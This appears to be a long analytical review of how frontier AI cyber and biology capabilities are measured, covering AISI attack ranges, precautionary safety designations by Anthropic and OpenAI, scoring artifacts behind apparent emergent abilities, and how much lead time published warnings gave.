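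These results leave little doubt that both models exceeded the trends, but by how much is unknown. The longest task in the test takes twelve hours, so if a model completes every task, the test can't show where it would start to fail. Six tasks are also a small sample, and AISI has few human timings for them. The suite is close to saturation, and without the token limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. AISI considers it unclear whether the two models mark a new trend or a single break from the old one.

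Expert-level scores also rose sharply. Mythos Preview succeeded at expert-level tasks 73% of the time, a year after a model first completed one. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, twenty times the limit in the time-horizon tests. Part of the score therefore reflects the larger token budget, although a well-funded attacker could also pay for that many tokens.

### Completing the ranges

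AISI's 32-step range, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company network from first exploration to full control. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. In its April 2026 evaluation, AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

The average number of completed steps rose less sharply than the number of complete attacks. Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps (69%) and completed three attacks, while the next best model, the older Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps (50%) and completed none. A reader tracking average steps would have seen models approaching the end of the range before April, when the first complete attacks were reported.

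The oldest models on AISI's chart, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were limited to 10 million tokens per attempt, while the newest could use 100 million. Models keep making progress as they use more tokens, so differences across the full chart reflect both better models and longer runs. The comparison between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 avoids this problem because both had ten attempts with a limit of 100 million tokens each.

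AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", focuses on technology that controls industrial equipment. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in the first round of tests, but AISI noted that the model got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability with industrial ones.

AISI then tested a newer version of the same model and reported in May that this version finished the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished the company network in 3 of 10. The newer version's improvement from three to six on the company network is weak evidence by itself, because two equally good versions would differ by at least that much in the newer one's favour nearly one time in five. A real gain is more likely because the newer version also finished "Cooling Tower", which no model had done before. AISI concluded that its estimates can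 change with later versions of the same model, which means an assessment can go out of date without a new release.

Both ranges simulate small networks with no defenders, and the model starts with access to the network. It is also not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm in a real company. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview can attack small, poorly protected systems by itself, but left open whether it could succeed against well-defended ones.

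Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.4-Thinking Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also reports progress on long scenarios. It found that GPT-5.4 completed some of the CyScenarioBench scenarios and clearly improved on GPT-5.2, though its performance still fell in long sequences that required consistent reasoning.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence from June, records the sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. This weakens the claim that Mythos Preview was uniquely dangerous. It also makes the rise in ability more credible, because two developers reached a similar level within weeks of each other. Epoch AI describes the next model, Claude Mythos 5, as only modestly better on cyber benchmarks. Models already score close to the maximum on the older tests, though, so a small gain in score could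 reflect a large gain in ability. AISI is building new ranges with active defences, which models are more likely to fail.

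## Judging a designation made because risk could not be ruled out

Developers have to decide how to release a model even when tests leave its danger in doubt. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI both used a precautionary designation in such cases, treating a model as if it had reached a threshold because tests could not rule that out. This designation is a decision about safeguards, but it is easy to misread as a measurement of what the model can do.

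### Three possible findings

A test can show that a model is below a threshold, show that it has reached the threshold, or leave the question undecided. Anthropic distinguishes rule-out tests from rule-in tests. A rule-out test sets a target that a dangerous model should meet, so a model that misses it is below the threshold. A rule-in test sets a higher bar, and a model that meets it reliably has reached the threshold. Most of Anthropic's tests are rule-out tests. Rule-in tests are much harder to run and usually involve trials with people.

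When a model meets a rule-out target, its developer loses one reason for thinking it safe but has not shown that it is dangerous. As models improve, they tend to meet the targets on inexpensive rule-out tests before anyone has run a convincing rule-in test, and until then the correct finding is "undecided".

Company policies handle this finding differently. The policy Anthropic followed in 2025 required stronger protections if a model reached a threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. It also allowed Anthropic to apply a higher standard than it was sure it needed. In both cases, Anthropic still had to rule out the need for the next standard up. OpenAI's framework leaves more to the judgement of its safety group and leadership, and OpenAI described its first High rating in biology as a precaution it had chosen to take. Google DeepMind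 can use its alert thresholds to report that a model is getting close without changing the model's formal status.

Acting on doubt makes sense when the two possible mistakes have very different costs. In an invented example, unnecessary safeguards cost 1 unit, releasing a dangerous model without safeguards causes an expected loss of 100 units, and the safeguards would prevent half of that loss. If p is the chance that the model has passed the threshold, the safeguards are worth having when

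p × 0.5 × 100 > 1

which is true whenever p is above 2%. A company could believe that a model is almost certainly below the threshold and still be right to designate it. So a designation alone doesn't tell a reader how likely the developer thinks the danger is.

The downsides of the designation are hard to measure in one unit, but Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes some of them. The main safeguard on Claude Opus 4 is a set of classifiers, separate models that read requests and answers and block a narrow range of dangerous material, at first only on biological weapons. They require a moderate amount of extra computing and sometimes block legitimate work. Anthropic lets vetted organisations apply for exemptions.

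### Claude Opus 4

After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, Anthropic decided that its next most advanced model, which turned out to be Claude Opus 4, would have ASL-3 protections even if it had not found them necessary. It wanted the protections ready before they were required, and it expected to need practice running them. The May designation was therefore partly planned, though Anthropic also reported that, after seeing the test results, it could not rule out the need for ASL-3.

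Those results were mixed. Anthropic had set two thresholds in advance for its long virology tasks, which involve designing a workflow and writing laboratory protocols. A score below 50% would rule out ASL-3, a score above 80% would rule it in, and a score in between would call for more evaluation. The model was allowed five attempts for the scores that follow.

| Task | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
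|---|---|---|
| Virology task 1 | 55% | 83% |
| Virology task 2 | 63.5% | 72% |

The two lines did not determine the verdict on either model. Opus 4 scored above the upper line on one task and between the lines on the other. Anthropic said these scores increased its concern, but it did not treat the 83% as proof that the model had crossed the threshold. Sonnet 4 scored between the lines on both tasks, but Anthropic still ruled out ASL-3 for it, noting that the scores were below the upper line.

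Anthropic relied on other evidence to distinguish Opus 4 from Sonnet 4. Biosecurity specialists from Deloitte spent three days probing the models and judged whether releasing them without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk. They found that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in some parts of the process of acquiring a weapon, while Sonnet 4 showed only modest improvements. Both models still made critical errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding. In the trial of written attack plans, the uplift from Opus 4 was just under the limit Anthropic considered acceptable, and the uplift from Sonnet 4 was well under it.

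The Virology Capabilities Test could no longer provide reassurance about risk. Anthropic had used the expert virologists' average score as its target, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already exceeded it while remaining at ASL-2.

Anthropic also favoured caution by testing many versions of each model during training and giving its decision-makers the highest score that any version achieved on each test. This guards against missing an ability that only some versions show. It also raises the reported scores slightly, because the best of several noisy results is usually higher than the true average.

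Anthropic's public explanation was a little more alarming than its system card. According to a press report reproduced on Longterm Wiki, chief scientist Jared Kaplan said that Opus 4 had outperformed earlier models at advising novices, and that Anthropic's modelling suggested that making a dangerous virus with its help "might be possible". Kaplan was still describing a risk that the company could not rule out. In the card, Anthropic says that it does not know how much hands-on laboratory skill matters compared with theoretical knowledge, or how uplift in a test translates to the real world. It seems fair to call this evidence undecided.

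### ChatGPT agent and the argument from small steps

OpenAI's tests gave even less reason to declare that ChatGPT agent had crossed a threshold. Most of its biology scores were close to those of o3, which OpenAI had released three months earlier and rated below High. OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but still rated it High.

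Seven outside experts each spent three to five hours with a helpful-only version and, on average, rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. The model answered knowledge and troubleshooting questions about as well as a specialist, but it was less reliable at operating tools. The experts thought that graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields would benefit most, because they already had laboratory experience and could judge the answers. An inexperienced user would still need practical skills, and the model's mistakes could waste months of work and thousands of dollars even for a semi-experienced user. But the experts thought that a resourceful, persistent novice could be a real threat.

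Specialists from the company Signature Science tested the model and found that it could summarise the literature on new biological threats but gave no significant help in designing one. Such help would have been a sign of the Critical level. SecureBio, another tester, thought that the model's skill at searching the literature gave it some new abilities that would be particularly useful to an attacker.

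OpenAI's previous models had already been close to the High threshold. Its main argument was that several recent improvements, each of which looked minor in isolation, could together move a model past it.

Simple arithmetic supports this argument. Imagine a test with a threshold of 60, on which the first model scores 40 and every later model scores 3 points more than the one before. Each score has a standard error of 3 points, so the difference between two scores has a standard error of

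√(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2

A gain of 3 points is well within that noise, so a developer that compares each model only with its predecessor will report "no significant change" seven times in a row. By then the score is 61, which is 21 points, or about five standard errors, above the first model's score. Developers should therefore compare each model with a fixed line, or at least with a much older model.

The argument's weakness is that it doesn't show which release crosses the threshold. It would have applied almost as well to o3 in April, and to whatever OpenAI released after ChatGPT agent. SecureBio's finding about literature searches gave OpenAI a specific reason to act in July, but the company still had to choose a point in a gradual rise in capability. The argument also needs evidence that the model is already near the threshold. In the same system card, OpenAI found that ChatGPT agent's cyber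 results were comparable to o3's and left its cyber rating below High.

### Google's alerts and OpenAI's cyber designations

Google DeepMind's results from the same summer could reflect similar doubt, reported under a different label. Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for cyber uplift, and in August 2025 Gemini 2.5 Deep Think passed the one for CBRN, but neither model received the company's equivalent of a High rating. Differences in company policy may explain why Google's models received lower formal ratings than its competitors' models, but a reader who compared only the ratings would have concluded that Google's were less dangerous.

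Google DeepMind also had less varied evidence. In June 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI counted the biology evaluations in the companies' model reports. About 80% of Google DeepMind's were automatically marked question sets, compared with about 50% of OpenAI's and 40% of Anthropic's. A high score on such a set is a good reason for a closer look, which is what an alert is for, but it is weak evidence of whether a novice could do the work.

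OpenAI extended the precautionary approach to cybersecurity in February 2026, when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High. Three months earlier, it had considered GPT-5.1-Codex-Max too inconsistent for that rating. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, and on 1 September it designated the model Critical.

The doubt about Astra lasted 25 days in public, while the doubt about biology has lasted since 2025, probably partly because cyber capabilities are easier to test. A tester can give a model a network to attack and see whether it succeeds. The largest trial so far of whether a model helps beginners in a laboratory took eight weeks of supervised work, and the result was still unclear. OpenAI also had more reason to settle a doubt about the Critical level quickly, because that rating can halt a model's further development.

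### Whether OpenAI cleared o1-preview too easily

The biosecurity researcher Luca Righetti argued in late 2024 that OpenAI should have been in doubt much sooner. That September, the company had concluded that o1-preview did not enable non-experts to create biological threats, because models could not replace hands-on laboratory skills. It released the model before finishing a laboratory test it was developing with Los Alamos National Laboratory, and relied on three multiple-choice tests in the meantime.

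Righetti asked whether each test was clearly easier than helping a real novice, and whether o1-preview clearly failed it. Only a clear failure on an easier test would support OpenAI's conclusion.

ProtocolQA was on the easier side, but o1-preview did not fail it. The model's final version scored 81%, while the test's creators had reported about 79% for human experts with internet access, a comparison OpenAI left out. On the test of tacit knowledge, a near-final version scored about 69%, and OpenAI gave no expert score. The model did worse than experts on Cloning Scenarios, scoring 39% against their 60%, where guessing would give 20%. But that test was built to measure help for professional biologists, and some biological threats involve no cloning of that kind, so a model could fail it and still be useful to a novice.

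Righetti also pointed out that a person and a model together may do much better than the model alone. In an earlier OpenAI test on long biology questions, novices raised their scores from 20–30% to 50–70% with GPT-4o, although the model later seemed to score close to zero on its own. The two tests may have used different questions or marking. If they used the same ones, a model's solo score would be a poor basis for ruling out that the model could help novices.

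He could not tell from the published tests whether o1-preview met OpenAI's definition of High, and he doubted that OpenAI could tell. He did not claim that the model was dangerous, and he credited the company with publishing enough detail for outsiders to check. His employer, Open Philanthropy, had funded two of the three tests, but he wrote in a personal capacity.

Figures OpenAI published later strengthen Righetti's case. In July 2025 OpenAI reported that the 80th-percentile expert with a PhD scored 63% on the tacit-knowledge test. If the questions had not changed, o1-preview had already beaten most experts on a test OpenAI had used as evidence that the model could not help beginners. OpenAI's open-ended version of ProtocolQA, which came with expert scores, also addressed two of the faults Righetti had identified.

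OpenAI's conclusion about o1-preview may have been right, since most beginners in the 2025 laboratory trial failed even with considerably more capable models. But the evidence OpenAI had did not establish that conclusion. Under a rule like Anthropic's, which requires the developer to show that a model is far enough below the threshold, the evidence on o1-preview would probably have counted as inconclusive eight months before Anthropic released Opus 4.

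### Whether the biology tests measure the danger

Three weeks after the release of Opus 4, Ho and Berg asked instead whether the tests gave good reason to think that large language models (LLMs) could help amateurs at all. They concluded that existing biology evaluations "do not provide strong evidence that LLMs can enable amateurs to develop bioweapons". They said this was largely because the evaluations show only a limited amount, and that what they do show makes the risk plausible. They therefore considered Anthropic "largely justified" in activating ASL-3.

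Epoch AI supported the designation because the evidence was weak. If the tests can show neither that a model is dangerous nor that it is safe, a policy that requires proof of safety calls for the stronger protections. Quoting only the first half of Epoch AI's conclusion makes it read as a criticism of the designation.

Ho and Berg called the evidence weak for several reasons. Low scores on public question sets are reassuring, but high scores are ambiguous because the questions leave out many of the difficulties of real work. Models had also come close to the maximum score on most of these sets. The other evaluations were often described too vaguely for outsiders to interpret. Companies have a legitimate reason to withhold dangerous details, but Ho and Berg thought the companies also left out harmless ones, such as the range of possible scores in Anthropic's trial.

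Ho and Berg then considered two objections a sceptic might raise: that the tests miss the physical skill people acquire only by doing experiments, and that an attacker needs a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. They accepted both points but thought neither was decisive. Virologists do not seem to rank physical skill far above the other obstacles, and quite a lot of people already have access to a laboratory. They expected that only trials of physical work could properly answer the sceptics, and even those trials might be too short or use tasks that are too simple.

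Anthropic had conceded part of this in its system card. It called written trials substantially weaker substitutes for real situations and said it had funded longer studies of laboratory skill. It kept some thresholds and results confidential because they were sensitive, but shared its full assessment with its outside testing partners. Those partners therefore have a basis for checking the conclusion, though the public has to trust the partners.

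According to the same review, Anthropic described ten biology evaluations for Opus 4, while OpenAI described four for o3 and o4-mini. Ho and Berg knew of no published information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested for biological risk at all. Thorough testing gives a company more chances to find a reason for doubt, so a company that doesn't test may never have to consider a precautionary designation, even though it has the least basis for ruling danger out. The absence of a designation is informative only if the developer has published serious tests.

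### What became of the designations

When Anthropic released Opus 4, it said that it was still evaluating whether the model needed ASL-3 and might return to the lower standard if it did not. The question was still open in October 2026. By then the company used the name CB-1 for the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make known chemical or biological weapons. In its summary of Claude Mythos 5.1, released that September, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was hard to say with full confidence whether any model passed this threshold. Anthropic had therefore not confirmed that Opus 4 or any of its successors passed it.

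Anthropic has instead extended the designation from one model to the next by comparison. It found Claude Opus 5.5 broadly as capable as earlier models that it had "conservatively treated" as having the CB-1 ability, so it treats Opus 5.5 the same way. Neither this reasoning nor the label is a finding that a model has the ability. *Section 2*, a set of third-party notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, marks the threshold for known weapons as "Likely Crossed", which is more definite than Anthropic's wording in October.

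The comparisons also now require less testing. Anthropic used only automated tests to assess Claude Haiku 5.5, its small model of October 2026, for this threshold, and treated it as CB-1 because it scored about the same as or higher than Claude Sonnet 5. A year earlier, Haiku 4.5 had been at ASL-2. Sonnet 5 has the same protections as Haiku 5.5, but its system card described Sonnet 5's uplift to people who otherwise lack the ability as limited, with some uncertainty. A reader could easily take "treated as CB-1" to mean that a model provides much more uplift than this.

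Once a company has applied the safeguards to all its models, it has little reason to pay for a trial to settle whether they were necessary. It would keep them after a null result if the next model might need them, and a positive result would not change the release. The 2025 laboratory trial was too imprecise to settle the question.

Anthropic has meanwhile turned to the next threshold. The contents list of its *Claude 4.1 System Card*, published with the August 2025 update to Opus 4, puts the tests for ruling out ASL-4 first and lists those for ASL-3 as additional. In November 2025, *Claude Opus 4.5*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, described the decision to keep that model at ASL-3 as non-trivial. By June 2026 the doubt was explicit in the system card reproduced in *Claude Fable 5*, which states that Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, but that this judgement was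 much less clear than for previous models. The card also states that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

Anthropic had rewritten that threshold by the time of the risk report covered in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The threshold had covered AI that could "significantly help" attackers with novel weapons, and it now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to the report, Anthropic's models may give relevant attackers significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, the company would have found it very hard to rule the ability out. The new wording may well describe the danger better, since experts are scarce and a model that replaces them matters more than one that assists them. But "below CB-2" may not mean what it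 meant a year earlier.

This newer verdict depends heavily on expert opinion. Anthropic based its decision about Opus 5.5 largely on specialists' findings that the model struggled to produce new ideas and made scientific errors that users outside the field did not notice. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes the same dependence and reports that the newest automated test for CB-2 known to MCNAIR dated from May 2026.

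OpenAI gave GPT-5 the same biology designation in August 2025, again as a precaution. In cybersecurity, the verdict on Astra comes closer to a confirmation than anything else in these cases, although the same company raised and resolved the doubt. The verdict does not confirm the earlier designation of GPT-5.3-Codex, because a later model's ability is not evidence that an older model had crossed a lower threshold.

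### What the date of a designation can tell

A precautionary designation marks when a company could no longer rule out an ability. The ability may have emerged earlier, at about the same time, later, or not at all.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, was the last of Anthropic's leading models to be firmly judged below the biology threshold. After that, only less capable models, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, got that verdict. If the verdict on Claude 3.7 Sonnet was right, a leading model could have crossed the threshold at any point in the following nineteen months, or might still not have crossed it by October 2026. If the verdict was wrong, a leading model had already crossed it. May 2025 falls within those nineteen months, but the evidence doesn't make it the most likely date.

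The date of a designation also depends on things other than the model's abilities. Companies test models when they are about to release them, so a designation can only come at a release or shortly before. The date may also depend on whether safeguards are ready. Anthropic had been preparing its ASL-3 protections for months and gave up fairly little by applying them in May. A company with no safeguards ready would have had a strong incentive to read unclear results as reassuring, because otherwise it would have had to delay its product.

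For Astra, by contrast, the verdict of 1 September 2026 gives a latest date by which, in OpenAI's judgement, a model had reached the Critical cyber level. The statement of 7 August does not give an earliest date, because "cannot rule out" is compatible with the ability having already existed for some time. A chart of AI capabilities over time should therefore show these designations as ranges and take the shape of its curve from test scores.

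## Telling a steady rise from a jump

Published scores can rise because models improved or because testers changed how they measured them. Readers therefore need to check that the scores on a curve are comparable before calling the rise steady or sudden. They also need to know how the test is scored, because some scoring methods make slow improvement look like a jump.

### Are the scores comparable?

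Two scores are directly comparable only if they come from the same test. After OpenAI made its capture-the-flag set harder in 2025, it had to rerun o3 on the new set to compare it fairly with newer models. In a hypothetical example, a model scores 60% on a test at release, and its successor scores 45% on a harder version. The successor looks worse until the old model is rerun on the harder version and scores 36%.

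A test can also become harder or easier while its questions stay the same. OpenAI made the grading of a multilingual test stricter between two system cards. The change would have lowered the earlier model's scores by about 3%, but OpenAI reprinted them unadjusted. A test also becomes easier for models that can browse if its answers appear online, so OpenAI left browsing models out of some comparisons.

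Elicitation has to be comparable too, as AISI's gain of nearly 10 points from two weeks of software work showed. AISI also found that in late 2024 the best software from outside developers raised the average success rate on SWE-bench, a public set of programming tasks, by almost 40% over the best result with minimal software. Even the strongest new models, run with minimal software, did not match the previous generation's best set-up. A chart that mixed the two kinds of result could show ability falling when it was rising.

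Giving every model the same software does not fully solve this problem, because the software may suit one model better than another. According to OpenAI's system card for o1-preview, METR found the model weaker than public models when it used simple software. With software adapted to o1-preview, it performed about as well as the best public model. The same adaptations had smaller and mixed effects on other models.

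Scores also depend on which version of a model is tested. o1-preview's score on high-school hacking challenges rose 16 points between its near-final and final versions. The final version roughly matched a version without safety training, so the near-final one may have been scoring below its real ability. On a chart that used the near-final score, those 16 points would wrongly appear as part of the next model's gain.

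A test can hide progress when models score close to its maximum. ChatGPT agent got a perfect score in six of eight categories on OpenAI's standard test of whether models produce disallowed content, and the company said the test no longer picked up small changes. On a harder set, ChatGPT agent scored 0.803 for threatening harassment and o3 scored 0.672. These tests measure safeguards, but capability tests have the same problem. Tests that are too hard also hide progress, because every model scores zero.

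Readers should also check whether a chart shows every model or only the best so far, as AISI's step lines do. A best-so-far line can rise through luck alone. If ten equally capable models take a test with a standard error of 3 points, the highest score will be nearly 5 points above their true level on average. The line would climb by about that much without any progress.

The time between releases affects how steep a rise looks. Claude Mythos Preview's gain on the Virology Capabilities Test looks like a jump when compared with a model released two months earlier. But Mythos Preview scored only about 14 points higher than o3, released a year earlier, so scores rose more slowly on average over that year than in the year before. A reader needs both comparisons to see that a rise followed a pause.

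### How scoring can turn a gradual gain into a jump

The arithmetic of AISI's 32-step range applies to any task in which a model gets credit only if every step succeeds. If a task has ten independent steps, each with chance s of success, the chance of completing it is s¹⁰. The table shows how that chance grows with s, for a single attempt and for pass@12.

| Success per step | Completes the task in one attempt | Completes it at least once in 12 attempts |
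|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 60% | 0.6% | 7% |
| 70% | 3% | 29% |
| 80% | 11% | 74% |
| 90% | 35% | 99% |
| 95% | 60% | over 99.9% |

With a single attempt, the model scores near zero until it succeeds at more than 70% of the steps. Its score then rises from 11% to 35% to 60% as its success rate per step rises from 80% to 90% to 95%. With twelve attempts, the score rises earlier and more steeply, but it stops being informative above a 90% success rate per step.

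Changing the number of attempts can also create a jump by itself. A model that succeeds in 5% of single attempts will succeed at least once in twelve attempts 46% of the time. If a developer gave one model a single attempt and the next model twelve, the second would score about nine times as high even if the two were equally capable.

A score of zero is especially hard to interpret. A model with a 50% chance of completing each step of a ten-step task would finish the whole task about once in 1,024 attempts, so 100 attempts would probably produce no successes. OpenAI warns that the confidence intervals it reports for single attempts can be too narrow on small tests, especially when success rates are close to 0% or 100%.

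Real tests are less extreme than this table because they mix easy and hard tasks, which models start to solve at different times. But *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that combining easy and hard questions can hide smoother progress within each group and create an apparent threshold. AISI partly avoids this problem by reporting cyber results separately for each level of difficulty.

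### The dispute over sudden abilities

Researchers have argued about these effects since 2022, mostly using tests of arithmetic and language. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They found that on some tasks, models did little better than guessing until they reached a certain size, and then improved sharply. GPT-3 models could hardly add or subtract three-digit numbers until they had 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

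Flat scores misled experts in one case. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing on a test of word meaning, and its developers suggested that its design might be the reason and proposed a change. PaLM, a later and larger model, did much better than guessing without that change.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps came from the scoring. If a model has a chance p of getting each token right, its chance of getting every token right in an L-token answer is roughly p^L. As in the ten-step task, a smooth rise in p can therefore produce a sharp rise in perfect answers.

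They tested this explanation on GPT-3 models doing multiplication and addition. When they gave credit only for perfect answers, performance rose suddenly with model size. When they counted the errors in the same answers, it improved smoothly. After they added more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance when only perfect answers counted. The largest model also had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest, so the results could not show any gradual rise between those two.

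Schaeffer and colleagues then examined claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Two scoring rules accounted for over 92% of the claimed abilities. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model assigns the correct option the highest probability. The researchers also made an "ability" appear suddenly in image models by choosing a pass mark for how accurately the models reproduced pictures.

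Wei and colleagues had already acknowledged that exact-match scoring could disguise gradual gains, but they thought this did not fully explain why the quality of intermediate steps also rose suddenly, or why jumps appeared on multiple-choice questions. Schaeffer and colleagues offered an explanation for the multiple-choice jumps. A model gets no credit on a question while the correct option is its second choice, even if the probability it gives that option is rising. When they scored LaMDA with the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the correct answers, its jumps disappeared. They offered no comparable explanation for the intermediate steps, and they did not claim that models cannot have emergent abilities.

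Later work found jumps that scoring does not seem to explain. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by their training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, instead of by size. On certain tasks, models stayed at the level of guessing until their loss fell below a threshold, even under a continuous measure. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a model cannot solve unless it has a minimum number of layers. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports breaks that appear together in several continuous measures. The last two results show that real jumps are possible, but they come from a specially designed task and small models, so they are weak evidence of how often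 jumps happen in frontier models.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, concludes that continuous measures smooth out some jumps but not all. One remaining pattern appears when researchers train the same model repeatedly from different random starting points. The runs can split into a group that has the ability and a group that lacks it, even when the average across all runs rises gradually. *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still described the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

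### When a smooth measure helps

Schaeffer and colleagues had recommended continuous measures as probably better for forecasting. In a follow-up paper, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) found that a smooth measure was not enough for forecasting. They studied five model families on twelve multiple-choice tests, starting with the probability a model gives to the correct answer out of everything it could write. On one science test, this probability closely followed the computing power used in training for about 90% of the questions.

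Comparing the correct answer with the wrong options listed in the question weakened the relationship. Only about 40% of the questions then showed an equally strong relationship, and using the Brier score made almost no difference. To predict the test result, a forecaster would also have to predict how likely a larger model would be to choose each wrong option.

A measure of a dangerous capability also has to track the harmful task itself. OpenAI recorded intermediate milestones in its simulated online shop, which no model could break into without being given part of the solution. Unaided models usually found two of the servers and then got stuck, so the milestones showed some progress even though their overall score was zero. But ChatGPT agent reached one milestone, finding a username, more often than other models, and OpenAI thought it had probably guessed the name. Counting that milestone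 as progress would have overstated the model's ability to break in.

An all-or-nothing score may reflect harm better, since an attack that fails at the ninth of ten steps may do no damage. The "mirage" argument is therefore no reason to be less concerned. If a model's success per step rises smoothly from 80% to 95%, its chance of completing a ten-step attack rises from 11% to 60%. Measuring success per step makes that change easier to foresee, but no less abrupt for the people under attack.

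### Extrapolating a doubling time

A comparable series still has to be projected at some rate. If an ability doubles every d months, it grows over a year by a factor of

2^(12/d)

For AISI's two estimates, 8 and 4.7 months, the factors are 2.8 and 5.9.

The gap matters more over longer periods. In September 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5's cyber horizon at 80% success was 16 minutes. Reaching eight hours would take a thirtyfold increase, or about 4.9 doublings. The table shows when the horizon would reach eight hours at four growth rates. Two of the rates come from Lyptus Research, a safety research firm whose study The Decoder covered in *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

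| Estimate | Doubling time | Eight-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Lyptus, since 2019 | 9.8 months | September 2029 |
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | December 2028 |
| Lyptus, since 2024 | 5.7 months | January 2028 |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | August 2027 |

Lyptus reports results at 50% success, so this calculation uses only its growth rate. Its two estimates differ only in the period they cover, but they give dates 20 months apart. Leaving any single model out of AISI's faster estimate would move the date by only a few months. The period is therefore the first thing to check in a forecast like this.

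All four dates now look too late. Claude Mythos Preview came out in April 2026, 16 months before the earliest date in the table, and solved all of AISI's longest tasks, though there are too few of them to establish an eight-hour horizon. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI's caution that its evidence does not show how the pace will change or when AI will reach particular thresholds.

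### Which parts of the record were gradual

Scores on AISI's written biology questions show the clearest gradual rise. AISI gave models the same private questions throughout, and the best score in 2025 was still well below the maximum. Because the line tracks the best score so far, luck could explain a rise of a few points, but not one of nearly 40. Scores on written troubleshooting probably rose gradually too, though faster. That result is less certain because AI models grade the answers and the best score is closer to the maximum.

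Two other biology results look more sudden. Image-based troubleshooting is the best candidate for a real jump in 2025, since models overtook the experts quickly. AISI repeated each task 20 times per model, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The Virology Capabilities Test is harder to judge because its all-or-nothing marking can make a rise look steeper, and because different testers produced the earlier and later scores.

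AISI's results on single cybersecurity tasks count as gradual up to late 2025. Success on apprentice-level tasks rose over about two years, and the length of tasks models could complete grew throughout, apparently at an increasing rate. A model first completed an expert-level task in 2025, which is consistent with a gradual rise because such a rise also has to produce a first success at some point.

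OpenAI's capture-the-flag scores can't show whether cyber capabilities rose steadily or jumped, because both the challenges and the test set-up changed during 2025. The only fair comparison is between o3 and GPT-5, which scored almost the same on the rebuilt set of challenges.

Progress on AISI's 32-step network in April 2026 looks sudden when measured by finished attacks, but less sudden when measured by the average number of steps completed. Only two models can be compared fairly, which is too few to show whether the rise was steady. On AISI's single tasks, the 2026 results clearly broke from the earlier trend, but only results from later models can show whether this was a single jump.

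## Measuring how much time the warnings left

Lead time is the time between a published warning sign and the event it warned of, so it measures how long readers had to act. The biology warnings that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2025 came 29 to 142 days before each company first treated a model as having reached its biology threshold. Their warnings from 2023 and 2024 came earlier but gave readers much less to act on.

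### The notices and what followed them

The table pairs each notice with the designation that followed it.

| Field | Date of notice | What the developer said | Later event | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 25 Jul 2023 | Anthropic: serious misuse possible in two to three years | Claude Opus 4 gets ASL-3 protections, 22 May 2025 | 667 |
| Biology | 12 Sep 2024 | OpenAI: help for experts may be a leading indicator | ChatGPT agent treated as High, 17 Jul 2025 | 308 |
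| Biology | 24 Feb 2025 | Anthropic: next model may need ASL-3 | Claude Opus 4, 22 May 2025 | 87 |
| Biology | 25 Feb 2025 | OpenAI: models "on the cusp" of helping novices | ChatGPT agent, 17 Jul 2025 | 142 |
| Biology | 19 Mar 2025 | Anthropic: models getting closer to the ASL-3 threshold | Claude Opus 4, 22 May 2025 | 64 |
| Biology | 18 Jun 2025 | OpenAI: upcoming models will reach High | ChatGPT agent, 17 Jul 2025 | 29 |
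| Cyber | 10 Dec 2025 | OpenAI: preparing as if each new model could be High | GPT-5.3-Codex treated as High, 5 Feb 2026 | 57 |
| Cyber | 5 Feb 2026 | OpenAI: first High rating | GPT-6 Astra designated Critical, 1 Sep 2026 | 208 |
| Cyber | 7 Aug 2026 | OpenAI: cannot rule out Critical | GPT-6 Astra, 1 Sep 2026 | 25 |

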